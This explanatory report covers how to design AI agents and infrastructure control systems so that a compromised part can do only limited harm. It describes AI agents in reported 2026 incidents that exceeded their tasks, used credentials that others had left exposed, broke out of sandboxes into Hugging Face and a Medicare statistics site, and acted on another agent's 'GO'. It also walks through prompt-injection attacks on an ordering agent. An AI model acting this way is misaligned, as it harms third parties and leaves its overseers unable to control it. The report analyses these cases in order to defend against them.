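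It also didn't show how hard a second computer would have been to capture, because the organizers handed over only one, the number Spire was designed to withstand losing. Voting may also fail to stop an intruder who takes over an operator's workstation and sends a valid command to open a breaker, since all four computers may correctly agree to carry it out. Spire also treats the field devices as the true record of the plant's condition, so a PLC that reports a false reading can mislead every computer at once.

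In 2018, Spire's developers ran a six-computer version of it with automatic reloading at a mothballed power plant, where it controlled three real breakers for six days. It caused no trouble and updated its screen faster than the plant's commercial system. Nobody attacked it, so the trial tested only whether Spire could do the job and left its security untested.

### When four controllers are worse than one

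Voting fails if the same flaw lets an attacker into every computer. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) notes that these methods depend on the computers failing independently, and suggests using different operating systems or separately written programs. Spire's developers used a tool that randomly rearranges the program each time it is built, so that an attack on one version is very unlikely to work on another.

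Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each of four computers, independently of the others. The chance of capturing none is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the chance of capturing exactly one is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2%. The group fails in the remaining 5.2% of cases, about half as often as a single controller. The advantage disappears as the attacker improves:

| Chance of capturing each computer | Chance that a single controller fails | Chance that a group of four fails |
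|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |

Above about 23%, the group is worse than one controller because the attacker has four targets and needs to capture only two.

Adding computers to allow reloading raises the chance of failure unless the reloading works. If six computers can still tolerate only one compromise, and each has a 10% chance of being captured over some period, the system has an 11% chance of failing. If the owner reloads all six often enough to divide that period into five intervals, and each computer has a 2% chance of being captured in each interval, the chance of failure over the whole period falls to about 3%. This assumes that each reload removes the attacker completely and that the attacker has to start again.

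AI threatens both diversity and reloading. Babay and colleagues accept that a determined attacker can eventually write a separate exploit for each version, and rely on reloading to prevent the attacker from finishing in time. Researchers have already used AI to adapt an exploit from one industrial controller to another in hours, for a few hundred dollars. If an AI attacker can find a flaw in every version before the next reload, running different versions on the four computers provides no benefit.

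Shared parts limit how reliable the group can be, even without such an attacker. If there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the operating system exposes every computer, the group will fail at least 5% of the time, however many computers the owner adds. Spire varied its own program, but its control computers all ran the same operating system, CentOS. The developers had removed known weaknesses by installing the latest version, but this would not have protected the computers from a flaw only the attacker knew about.

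Defenders could use AI to write more varied software, but varying the kind of device as well may be safer. A float switch has no code to exploit, so an attacker who has broken every version of the control software still can't overfill the tank.

### Stopping too often

Every device that can stop a plant can also stop it by mistake. If a plant has 50 such devices and each trips falsely once in 10 years, it will average five false shutdowns a year. Staff may then bypass the devices that trip most often, which leaves the plant without their protection in a real emergency. Restarting can also be hazardous, because temperatures and pressures change quickly and workers may be doing tasks they rarely practise.

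Plants can reduce false trips by fitting three sensors and stopping only when at least two give readings beyond the limit. This costs more, and the sensors should be of different makes if they contain software. Plants can also limit the disruption from a trip by stopping as little of the process as possible. The cheese factory's diversion valve, for example, can return cold milk to the tank while the rest of the factory keeps working.

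Shutting down the cheese factory would halt production for at least a week, while a food safety violation could close it for three months, or about 13 weeks. To minimize lost production alone, the owner should stop whenever the chance that a mismatch is real and would lead to such a closure exceeds 1 in 13, or about 8%. Possible illness among customers strengthens the case for stopping.

An attacker may also cause shutdowns deliberately. The Triton malware shut a plant down twice, apparently without the attackers intending it, and that would have been enough for someone who wanted only to halt production. This risk is a reason to keep safety controllers off shared networks and to prepare for a quick, checked restart, but it is a poor reason to remove the shutdown where the plant could otherwise explode.

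### Processes that have no safe way to stop

Some processes remain dangerous after they stop. A chemical reactor may need cooling long after its feed has been cut off, so a device that cuts power to the whole plant could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Engineers have to choose a safe position for each part. When power fails, for example, a feed valve might spring shut and a cooling valve spring open. At the water works, stopping the chlorine pump prevents an overdose but could send untreated water into the pipes, so the interlock may also have to close the outlet while the town draws on its tanks.

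A protective relay on a power grid can black out customers if it trips unnecessarily, but if it fails to trip, a fault can destroy a transformer. Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, in *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, therefore designed a system that keeps a substation's protection working correctly after an attacker has compromised a relay. It must decide within 4.167 milliseconds, a quarter of one cycle on a 60 Hz grid, which leaves no time to ask a control centre. Johns Hopkins University's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems* says Sandia's attackers also targeted this version in 2022, with relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy. In *ByzSec*, Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues (2024) reported that a later design met the performance requirements of large power grids at a reasonable cost.

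Voting is most useful where stopping is dangerous, because it lets the process continue when one of the voting computers is compromised. If the process can stop safely, a simple device outside the network is usually a better first purchase, because its protection doesn't depend on the attacker failing to break into a second computer. Physical limits can also protect a process that can't stop safely if they restrict its range instead of switching it off, as the mechanical stop on the cooling valve does.

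The owner can also limit the possible harm by storing less hazardous material. A plant that stores one day's supply of chlorine can't leak more than that. But this conflicts with planning for isolation, which may require enough chemicals to last for months without deliveries. Keeping the stock in separate tanks and connecting only one at a time would partly meet both needs, as long as workers have to make each connection by hand.

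## Limiting what a compromised AI agent can do

An AI agent needs limits that work whatever the cause of its misbehavior, because its owner often can't tell at first why it is misbehaving. A float switch, for example, stops a tank from overflowing whether an attacker, a faulty program or a tired operator left the pump running. Applying assumed breach to an agent means working out the worst it could do with all its permissions, then cutting them until the owner could tolerate that harm.

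Suppose a water utility uses an agent to order supplies. The agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices, checks the stock and places orders of up to $1,000 each from the utility's account.

### Three ways an agent can go wrong

An attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, a method known as prompt injection. A language model processes its owner's request and a supplier's invoice as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish commands from other text. If the invoice contains an instruction to order from a different company, the agent may follow it.

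An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials and place orders without involving the agent, or tamper with something the agent depends on, such as a plug-in or its stored notes.

An AI agent can cause harm even when there is no attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user intended. For example, an agent told never to let the chlorine run out might order ten years' supply.

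Each problem needs its own remedy. Training a model to ignore planted instructions won't stop someone who has its password, and changing the password won't restrain an agent that overreaches on its own.

These problems can also occur together. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, used login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet, and acted on messages from one another. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security failure, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned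 models* that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An owner who waited to determine whether the cause was a security failure or misalignment would have acted too late.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

The most basic limit is to give the agent few permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to give agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks. The ordering agent needs to read stock levels and buy from approved suppliers. It does not need to add a supplier, change a bank account or open the payroll. If it has no permission to do these things, an attacker who captures it can't use it to do them.

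Permissions can also expire. A credential that lasts 15 minutes is of little use to a thief who finds it the next day. Expiry helps less against planted instructions, because an agent that is still running receives a new credential when the old one expires. Keeping permissions narrow is therefore more important than making them expire.

Confined execution means running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds only the files for the current task. The sandbox should connect only to a short list of addresses, such as the stock database and the suppliers' order pages. The owner needs both restrictions because an agent with an open network connection could send out any file it can read, and one with unrestricted access to the file system might alter the settings that limit its network. Every service on the list also becomes part of the boundary and needs its own protection.

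Some actions need a person's approval, but asking too often is dangerous because people start clicking "approve" by reflex. Huang and Zhou (2026) describe this "approval fatigue" in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. They recommend that software first apply rules to block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that a person reviews only the rest. The sorting depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. An order for gloves might go through automatically, while a change to a chlorine delivery would wait for a person's approval.

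The approval should come through a channel that no agent can write to, or another agent's "GO" may be mistaken for permission. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia that March. It argues that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An employee who sees only a finished order and the agent's confident explanation can approve or block the order but has little basis for judging it.

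Owners can make many actions reversible by adding a delay. If the utility holds each order for an hour before sending it, staff can cancel a bad batch at no cost. An agent that edits documents can instead save the earlier version before each change. Delay doesn't help when an action does immediate harm, and nobody can recall confidential data once it has left. Equipment that could injure someone still needs a physical interlock that the agent can't override.

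A spending cap limits the damage when the other measures fail. Huang and Zhou make budget caps the outermost of a series of nested limits, with the sandbox at the centre and file, network and rate restrictions in between.

The last measure is a cut-off that the agent cannot reach. In one possible design, a separate gateway, not the agent, holds the utility's credentials and places orders on the agent's behalf. A monitoring computer that the agent can't control sends the gateway a signal every minute. If the signal stops, the gateway closes, much as a feed valve springs shut when the power fails. An attacker who blocks the signal would therefore only stop the agent from placing orders.

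The gateway also deals with stolen credentials. If a thief has copied a supplier password from the agent, that password still works after the agent is switched off, so the cut-off has to remove access as well as halt the program. The cut-off should also be easy to use on suspicion alone, which is realistic only if the utility has another way to order chlorine in the meantime.

### CaMeL and the separation of data from commands

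The best-developed technical defence against prompt injection is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models, one to plan and one to read. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper about one of its successors, explains how CaMeL works. Applied to the ordering agent, it would go like this:

1. An employee asks the agent to pay this month's chlorine invoice. A planning model sees this request but not the invoice, and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
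2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. It can't operate tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that inspects the action and the labels and then allows or refuses it.

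If the invoice includes an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, separating the two models is enough to stop the attack, because the program has no step that sends the list.

The attacker can still redirect the payment by putting a false account number on the invoice. The program was already set to read an account number, and the quarantined model may accurately extract the false one. Only the labels can catch this, because they show that the number came from the invoice. A policy can then refuse to pay any account number that didn't come from the utility's own records.

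Tests show how much depends on the policies. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured CaMeL against attacks that plant false data, using simulated email, banking and other office tasks:

| Defence | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| CaMeL's two models, without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with ordinary policies | 23.1% |
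| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

Strict tracking also covers indirect influence. If a figure on the invoice determines which of two payments the program makes, that choice counts as untrusted too. The perfect score came with carefully written policies for a known set of tasks, and according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces. A utility would have to anticipate every kind of payment its staff might legitimately request.

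CaMeL looks much stronger in *AutoDojo* (2026), where about 0 to 3% of attacks succeeded across five models. The results are compatible because *AutoDojo* tested planted instructions, which CaMeL was built to stop, while the other study tested planted false data.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. AutoDojo reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 67% of tasks without a defence and 26% with CaMeL. The newer GPT-5.4-mini completed 53% with CaMeL. That fits the expectation in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that this loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some tasks will remain awkward. For example, an employee who tells the agent to "deal with whatever this email asks for" wants the email to determine the plan, which CaMeL prevents.

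*Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to groups of agents. In its example, an attacker plants instructions in a database. One agent reads the database and reports to a coordinating agent, so the planted text can reach the coordinator too. The extended design treats the text as untrusted in both agents.

CaMeL checks each action against its policies when the program reaches it, so it may refuse an action halfway through a job. CaMeLoT instead checks a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way of writing rules about the order of events. These rules can require approval before any payment, or require an agent that opens an account for a contractor to eventually close it.

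These measures don't protect a password that someone has already stolen. CaMeL also treats its planner as trustworthy, so if the planner tries to do more than it should, only the policies can stop it.

### A bound on the worst case

An owner can calculate the most an agent could lose before anyone stops it:

**Worst-case loss = the smaller of C and L × R × T**

- C is the total spending cap.
- L is the largest loss from one action.
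- R is the number of actions per hour.
- T is the number of hours until the cut-off.

The ordering agent can lose up to $1,000 per order. If it places 20 orders an hour and staff take three hours to cut it off, the most it can lose is $1,000 × 20 × 3, or $60,000. An agent that places 2,000 orders an hour could lose up to $6 million in the same three hours.

| Actions per hour | Time to cut-off | Loss without a total cap | Loss with a $10,000 total cap |
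|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 hours | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 3 hours | $6 million | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 30 minutes | $1 million | $10,000 |
| 2,000 | 18 seconds | $10,000 | $10,000 |

To match the cap by fast reactions alone, staff would have to notice the trouble, understand it and cut the agent off within 18 seconds, which people can't do reliably. Human response can be a useful second limit, but at this speed software has to apply the main limit before each action.

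People also cannot keep up by reviewing every action. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as counting "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the July intrusion. A reviewer who spent one minute on each action would need more than eight working weeks to check 20,000.

The cap works only if the owner sets it up carefully. If the accounting system adds up orders once an hour, the fast agent can spend $2 million between totals, so the gateway has to deduct each order from the remaining budget before placing it. If the cap applies to each agent separately, 100 copies can spend $1 million, so it should apply to the account they share. A cap that resets every night also lets losses accumulate until someone notices. OpenAI took 54 days to record an intrusion by one of its agents into an Australian government website, and over that period a daily cap of $10,000 would allow a loss of $540,000.

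The formula works for money because someone can state L, the largest loss one action can cause. The loss from reading a confidential file may be hard to estimate, and a single wrong command to a breaker can black out a town. Where L is that large or nobody can estimate it, capping the number of actions doesn't help much, and the owner has to withhold permission for the action entirely.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

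The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Network isolation failed because the test machines relied on a shared service that could reach the internet and had flaws nobody knew about.

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

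Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems on its own, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

The delay looks worse when measured from the first warning in late May, when one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

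OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training and built more isolated sandboxes. It designed the new network controls so that a compromised machine or service can't open a path to the internet by itself. Its technical report concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory when its stronger models use tools in tests. The monitoring software reads the models' written reasoning and pages staff when it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly requires staff to justify continuing rather than pausing, but an agent that takes 2,000 actions an hour could still take 1,000 before the pause. OpenAI says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic.

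OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had already used lessons from this incident to improve its monitoring. OpenAI also found that the agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This reduction is useful, but it does not contain the agents. If one run in a million still went wrong, a billion runs would produce a thousand incidents.

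### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July, soon after OpenAI's. According to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the infrastructure of three organizations. The boundary between the test environment and the internet failed. Any developer that tests agents on someone else's machines faces a similar problem, because it depends on isolation it didn't build.

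OpenAI had asked the agent in the Australian case to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. On 19 June, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had access to live websites, and no external control restricted it to their public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released in parliament. The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

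OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the website, on 10 September. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the team used a general email address. The agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

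| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovered it | 19 to 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Time from break-in to notice | About 10 days | 83 days |

The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized, admitted that it should have handled its response better, and set out stronger safeguards. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized again before a parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures.

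The damage in Australia seems to have been slight, but the case is in some ways more worrying than the one at Hugging Face, because many more companies will ask an agent to look up figures than will run hacking tests with the safeguards turned off. The delay also means that an organization can't count on an agent's owner to warn it promptly, so it needs to be able to detect and stop an intruding agent on its own, as Hugging Face did.

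### Where the comparison with infrastructure fails

Much of this advice comes from power grids and water works, and an agent differs from a breaker in ways that weaken it.

An engineer can test how a breaker fails and expect the next one to fail in much the same way, but an agent that meets a barrier may look for another way to finish its task. OpenAI rebuilt the compromised service in early July, and by 8 July its agents had regained internet access by a different route. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes between accidents and adversaries for this reason. Automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading in a falling stock market, suit systems that run out of control by accident, because breaking the connection ends the trouble. An AI system that works against its operators will adapt, so stopping it takes a planned series of stronger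 measures. OpenAI's agents fall somewhere between the two, because they adapted in order to pass a test, with no evident aim of resisting their owner.

The agents' persistence was part of the problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents working on those 198 accounted for most of the discussion about how to get around the restrictions. An owner can reduce this risk with little effort by letting an agent report that a task is impossible and by giving it a time limit. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely when a task is broken or can't be done.

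An agent can also be copied, which helps both its owner and an attacker. The owner can replace a compromised agent with a clean copy in seconds, while a grid company may wait months for a new controller. But this works only if the owner also removes the cause of the fault, such as a stolen password or a poisoned note in the agent's memory. If the model itself tends to overreach, every new copy will too. A thousand copies that read the same planted instruction may also make the same mistake at once, just as identical relays share a weakness.

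The third difference matters most in everyday use. A waterworks can disconnect its control network from the outside world and keep pumping, because the pumps and the water are on site, but the ordering agent can do almost nothing without email, the stock database and the suppliers' websites. Huang and Zhou acknowledge this drawback, and describe the designer's central problem as finding the tightest confinement in which the agent can still do its job. Owners will be under constant pressure to add connections. The service that let OpenAI's agents out was there for the routine purpose of installing software.

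An owner can sometimes choose a middle option. The ordering agent could lose its permission to buy but still read stock levels and draft orders for a person to send. This keeps much of the agent's value and reduces the worst case from $10,000 to a bad draft, provided someone reads the drafts.

### Powerful insiders, or models that nobody should keep

People who accept that an agent may be compromised still disagree about what to do about it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. In his view, which The Next Web reported, an authorized person must always be able to stop a model mid-task.

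Banks have long used spending limits, second signatures and audits to manage the risk of employee theft, without needing to know which employees are dishonest. Most of the limits described above are versions of these controls. Microsoft's commercial interest in companies using agents doesn't make the comparison wrong.

In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain in tests. Some believe the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

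They point to differences between AI agents and human insiders. A dishonest clerk works at human speed, can't copy himself, has reason to fear prison and is unlikely to discover an unknown flaw in the bank's vault. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents left, so the failure wasn't due to neglecting containment. The main model in that incident was never meant for release, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented the incident. In response to the Axios report, Anthropic similarly said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

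OpenAI had left out several of the limits it uses for its products. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, and early warnings didn't reach the people who needed them. Defenders of containment can therefore argue that the incident shows one barrier failed, but is more limited evidence of how a full set of independent barriers would perform. That argument is fair for the models of July 2026, but weaker for models that are better at finding flaws, because most of the barriers are software.

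Containment would still be needed if one company stopped developing its models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and their users won't all be careful. A utility or a bank has to prepare for hostile agents from outside, whatever the AI laboratories decide.

OpenAI has combined the two positions. It strengthened its controls and resumed some work, but as of late August its largest planned training run was still on hold until it had more evidence that the models would behave. An owner with far less at stake can apply the same test by asking whether the possible harm has a limit that the agent can't remove. The water utility's ordering agent can lose at most $10,000, because a gateway the agent can't reach enforces that limit. A laboratory that can't set a comparable limit for its strongest model, or must rely on software the model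 might defeat, has a good reason not to run it yet.

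## Keeping services running when AI is withdrawn

A water utility can disconnect an AI agent on suspicion alone only if it can keep supplying water without the agent. If the agent orders chlorine, someone in the office can phone the supplier instead. But if the agent schedules the pumps, and the last employee who did that job retired two years ago, the town may run out of water once the agent is disconnected. Disconnecting it is still the safe response to a breach, but a manager who knows the risk will wait for better evidence, and the attacker can use the delay.

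An AI system can also become unavailable without an attack. An operator that isolates its control network, as CI Fortify advises, loses any AI that runs in the cloud, perhaps for months. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, expects a correction in the AI market and asks what operators would do if an AI application "becomes unavailable overnight". His question is fair, but his advice to install more network monitoring deserves some caution because his company, Dragos, sells it.

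### Advice and direct control

The effect of withdrawing AI depends on whether it advises operators or runs the equipment. Water Online (2026) describes assistants that use SCADA data, hydraulic models and repair records to answer operators' plain-English questions, such as why the flow in one zone dropped overnight. Without the assistant, the operator has to check the same sources, which takes longer. If an AI has been setting the pump speeds, a person or another system has to take over at once.

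HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* says that utilities use AI to balance load and spot unusual behaviour on the grid, and that transport systems use it to coordinate traffic. OpenMined's *Moving fast doesn't have to break things* also lists real-time load management and the recent use of groups of agents to support decisions. Neither description is detailed enough to show how often a person approves an action before the equipment carries it out.

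The chemical industry offers a clearer example of direct control. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 35-day field test in which an AI controlled part of a chemical plant, run by the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR. It also cites later installations at ENEOS Materials. Separate safety systems could still shut the process down. The essay adds that AI in the chemical plants documented so far almost always advises or optimizes. Lee writes that some companies are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms, not that agents already run them.

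In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It recommends sending data out of the plant to the AI, so that the AI needs no standing connection into the plant. It also recommends involving a person wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

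Under the guidance, operators should be able to return every AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual operation. They should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before they stop using it, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. They should also agree with suppliers on when operators may switch off AI features built into a device, and ask whether the device can work without the internet. The guidance is voluntary and sets no minimum duration for the fallback, so a manual mode that works for only one afternoon would meet it.

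### The Carnegie paper and the cost of waiting

On 3 December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, published *Load-Bearing*, a paper on the same dependence. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in or reverse course.

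AI itself depends on some of the services it supports, including power, water and telecommunications. This matters most during recovery. If a grid operator relies on an AI in a distant data centre to plan a black start, the blackout may take that AI offline too. Any AI that helps restart a grid therefore needs to run on an on-site computer with its own power supply.

Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments, companies and non-governmental bodies apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology when they use AI in infrastructure. They want this work to start now, before changing course becomes "prohibitively costly". They think the AI build-out has enough momentum to continue under the added burden of these measures, but only for a limited time.

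Before a utility signs a contract for an AI system, it can insist on the right to switch the AI off and leave the old pump controller wired in, both at little cost. Five years later, it may have scrapped the controller, and the people who understood it may have left. In *AI Guardrails #3*, Bochman similarly advises water utilities to write their own safety rules before they start using AI, because he doesn't expect the federal government or the AI companies to write them.

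It is much less certain when the changes that are cheap now will become expensive. The history of utilities and the internet supports the general warning but doesn't show how soon this will happen. The timing probably varies by task. A plant that still has its old controllers may have years to act, while a call centre that has already let most of its staff go may have to rehire them.

### A ladder of fallbacks

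Suppose an AI decides when to run the pumps that fill a town's water tower. If the utility withdraws it, there are five fallbacks, usually in descending order of convenience:

1. Another AI model takes over the schedule.
2. A fixed rule starts the pump when the tower is 40% full and stops it at 90%.
3. Operators watch the level and run the pump themselves.
4. The utility reduces the service, for example by banning garden watering.
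5. The utility stops the supply and sends out tankers.

The second model can take over in seconds, but it may share a flaw with the first. If both read the same poisoned document, both may follow the instructions in it. They may also share a supplier, since products from two companies can use the same underlying model. Sneider (2026), in *Operational Resilience When AI Becomes Load-Bearing*, reports that Anthropic's Claude went down for every customer worldwide on 2 March 2026. A utility whose main and backup products both used Claude would have lost both.

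Even a small overlap in what causes two models to fail makes them much more likely to be down at the same time. Suppose each model is unavailable on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both are down on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If a fifth of the first model's failures have a cause that also stops the second, both are down about once every 16 months.

If a shared supplier fails, many services can also stop at once, including the neighbouring utilities that would normally lend staff. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure for similar reasons. ARI (2026) argues that existing rules don't adequately manage risks to the whole sector. According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group warns that one attack could spread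 across several industries, and designation would unlock federal help with security. That help might make a failure less likely, but each utility would still need a fallback.

A fixed rule doesn't depend on a supplier, but it can go out of date. Suppose the tower holds 1,000 cubic metres and the pump delivers 350 an hour. When engineers wrote the rule, the town used 300 an hour in the evening, so the pump could keep up. New houses have since raised evening use to 450. If the pump starts when the tower is 40% full, the tower loses 100 cubic metres an hour and runs dry four hours into a five-hour peak.

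Nobody noticed the problem because the AI had been filling the tower early. Starting the pump at 60% would fix it. The utility could find such errors by comparing the AI's schedule each day with what the old rule would have done. It should also keep the rule where the AI can't edit it, so that an attacker who takes control of the AI can't use it to tamper with the fallback too.

### Doctors' detection rates after routine AI use

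The third fallback depends on people who may be out of practice, a risk Bainbridge warned about with automation in general. The most direct evidence of this risk with AI comes from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

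| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination.

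The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which may partly reflect unusually good results returning to normal. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

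A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that chance could easily explain. Inexperienced doctors found more while using AI, but showed no significant gain or loss after it was withdrawn.

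Other evidence is also fairly reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* comments on a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection rates held up over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade once AI is withdrawn. That is more encouraging for an outage of several months than for its first days. Doctors in both countries also kept performing colonoscopies themselves. An operator whose AI does the whole job gets no such practice and might lose more skill.

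### Ten employees and 1,000 cases a day

Even skilled employees can be too few to handle the volume of work. Suppose a water utility receives 1,000 reports and requests a day, from burst mains to billing questions. AI agents handle 900 and ten employees handle 100. If the utility disconnects the agents and the employees double their output to 200 cases a day, the backlog grows by 800 a day and reaches 2,400 after three days.

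If the employees take cases in order of arrival, someone who reports a burst main on the second morning waits behind 800 older cases, which is four days' work. The utility therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of cases come first. Suppose 150 of each day's cases are urgent. Ten people can handle all of them, but only if they can tell which cases are urgent, and the agents used to do that sorting.

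The next table assumes an eight-hour day and that each employee not busy sorting handles 20 cases.

| Time to sort each case | Employees needed for sorting | Cases the others can handle | Urgent cases left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 1 minute | About 2 | About 158 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | About 6 | 75 | 75 |

If every case got a careful three-minute assessment, half the urgent ones would not be reached. A phone menu might sort most cases without any AI by asking callers whether water is coming through the road.

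The backlog also outlasts the outage. Once the agents return, they and the staff can handle 1,000 cases a day, which is just enough for the new ones, so the 2,400 old cases remain. If the employees keep up their doubled output, clearing the backlog takes 24 days. Doubling the number of agents would clear it in under three days, but the utility would be giving extra work to a system it had only just started to trust again.

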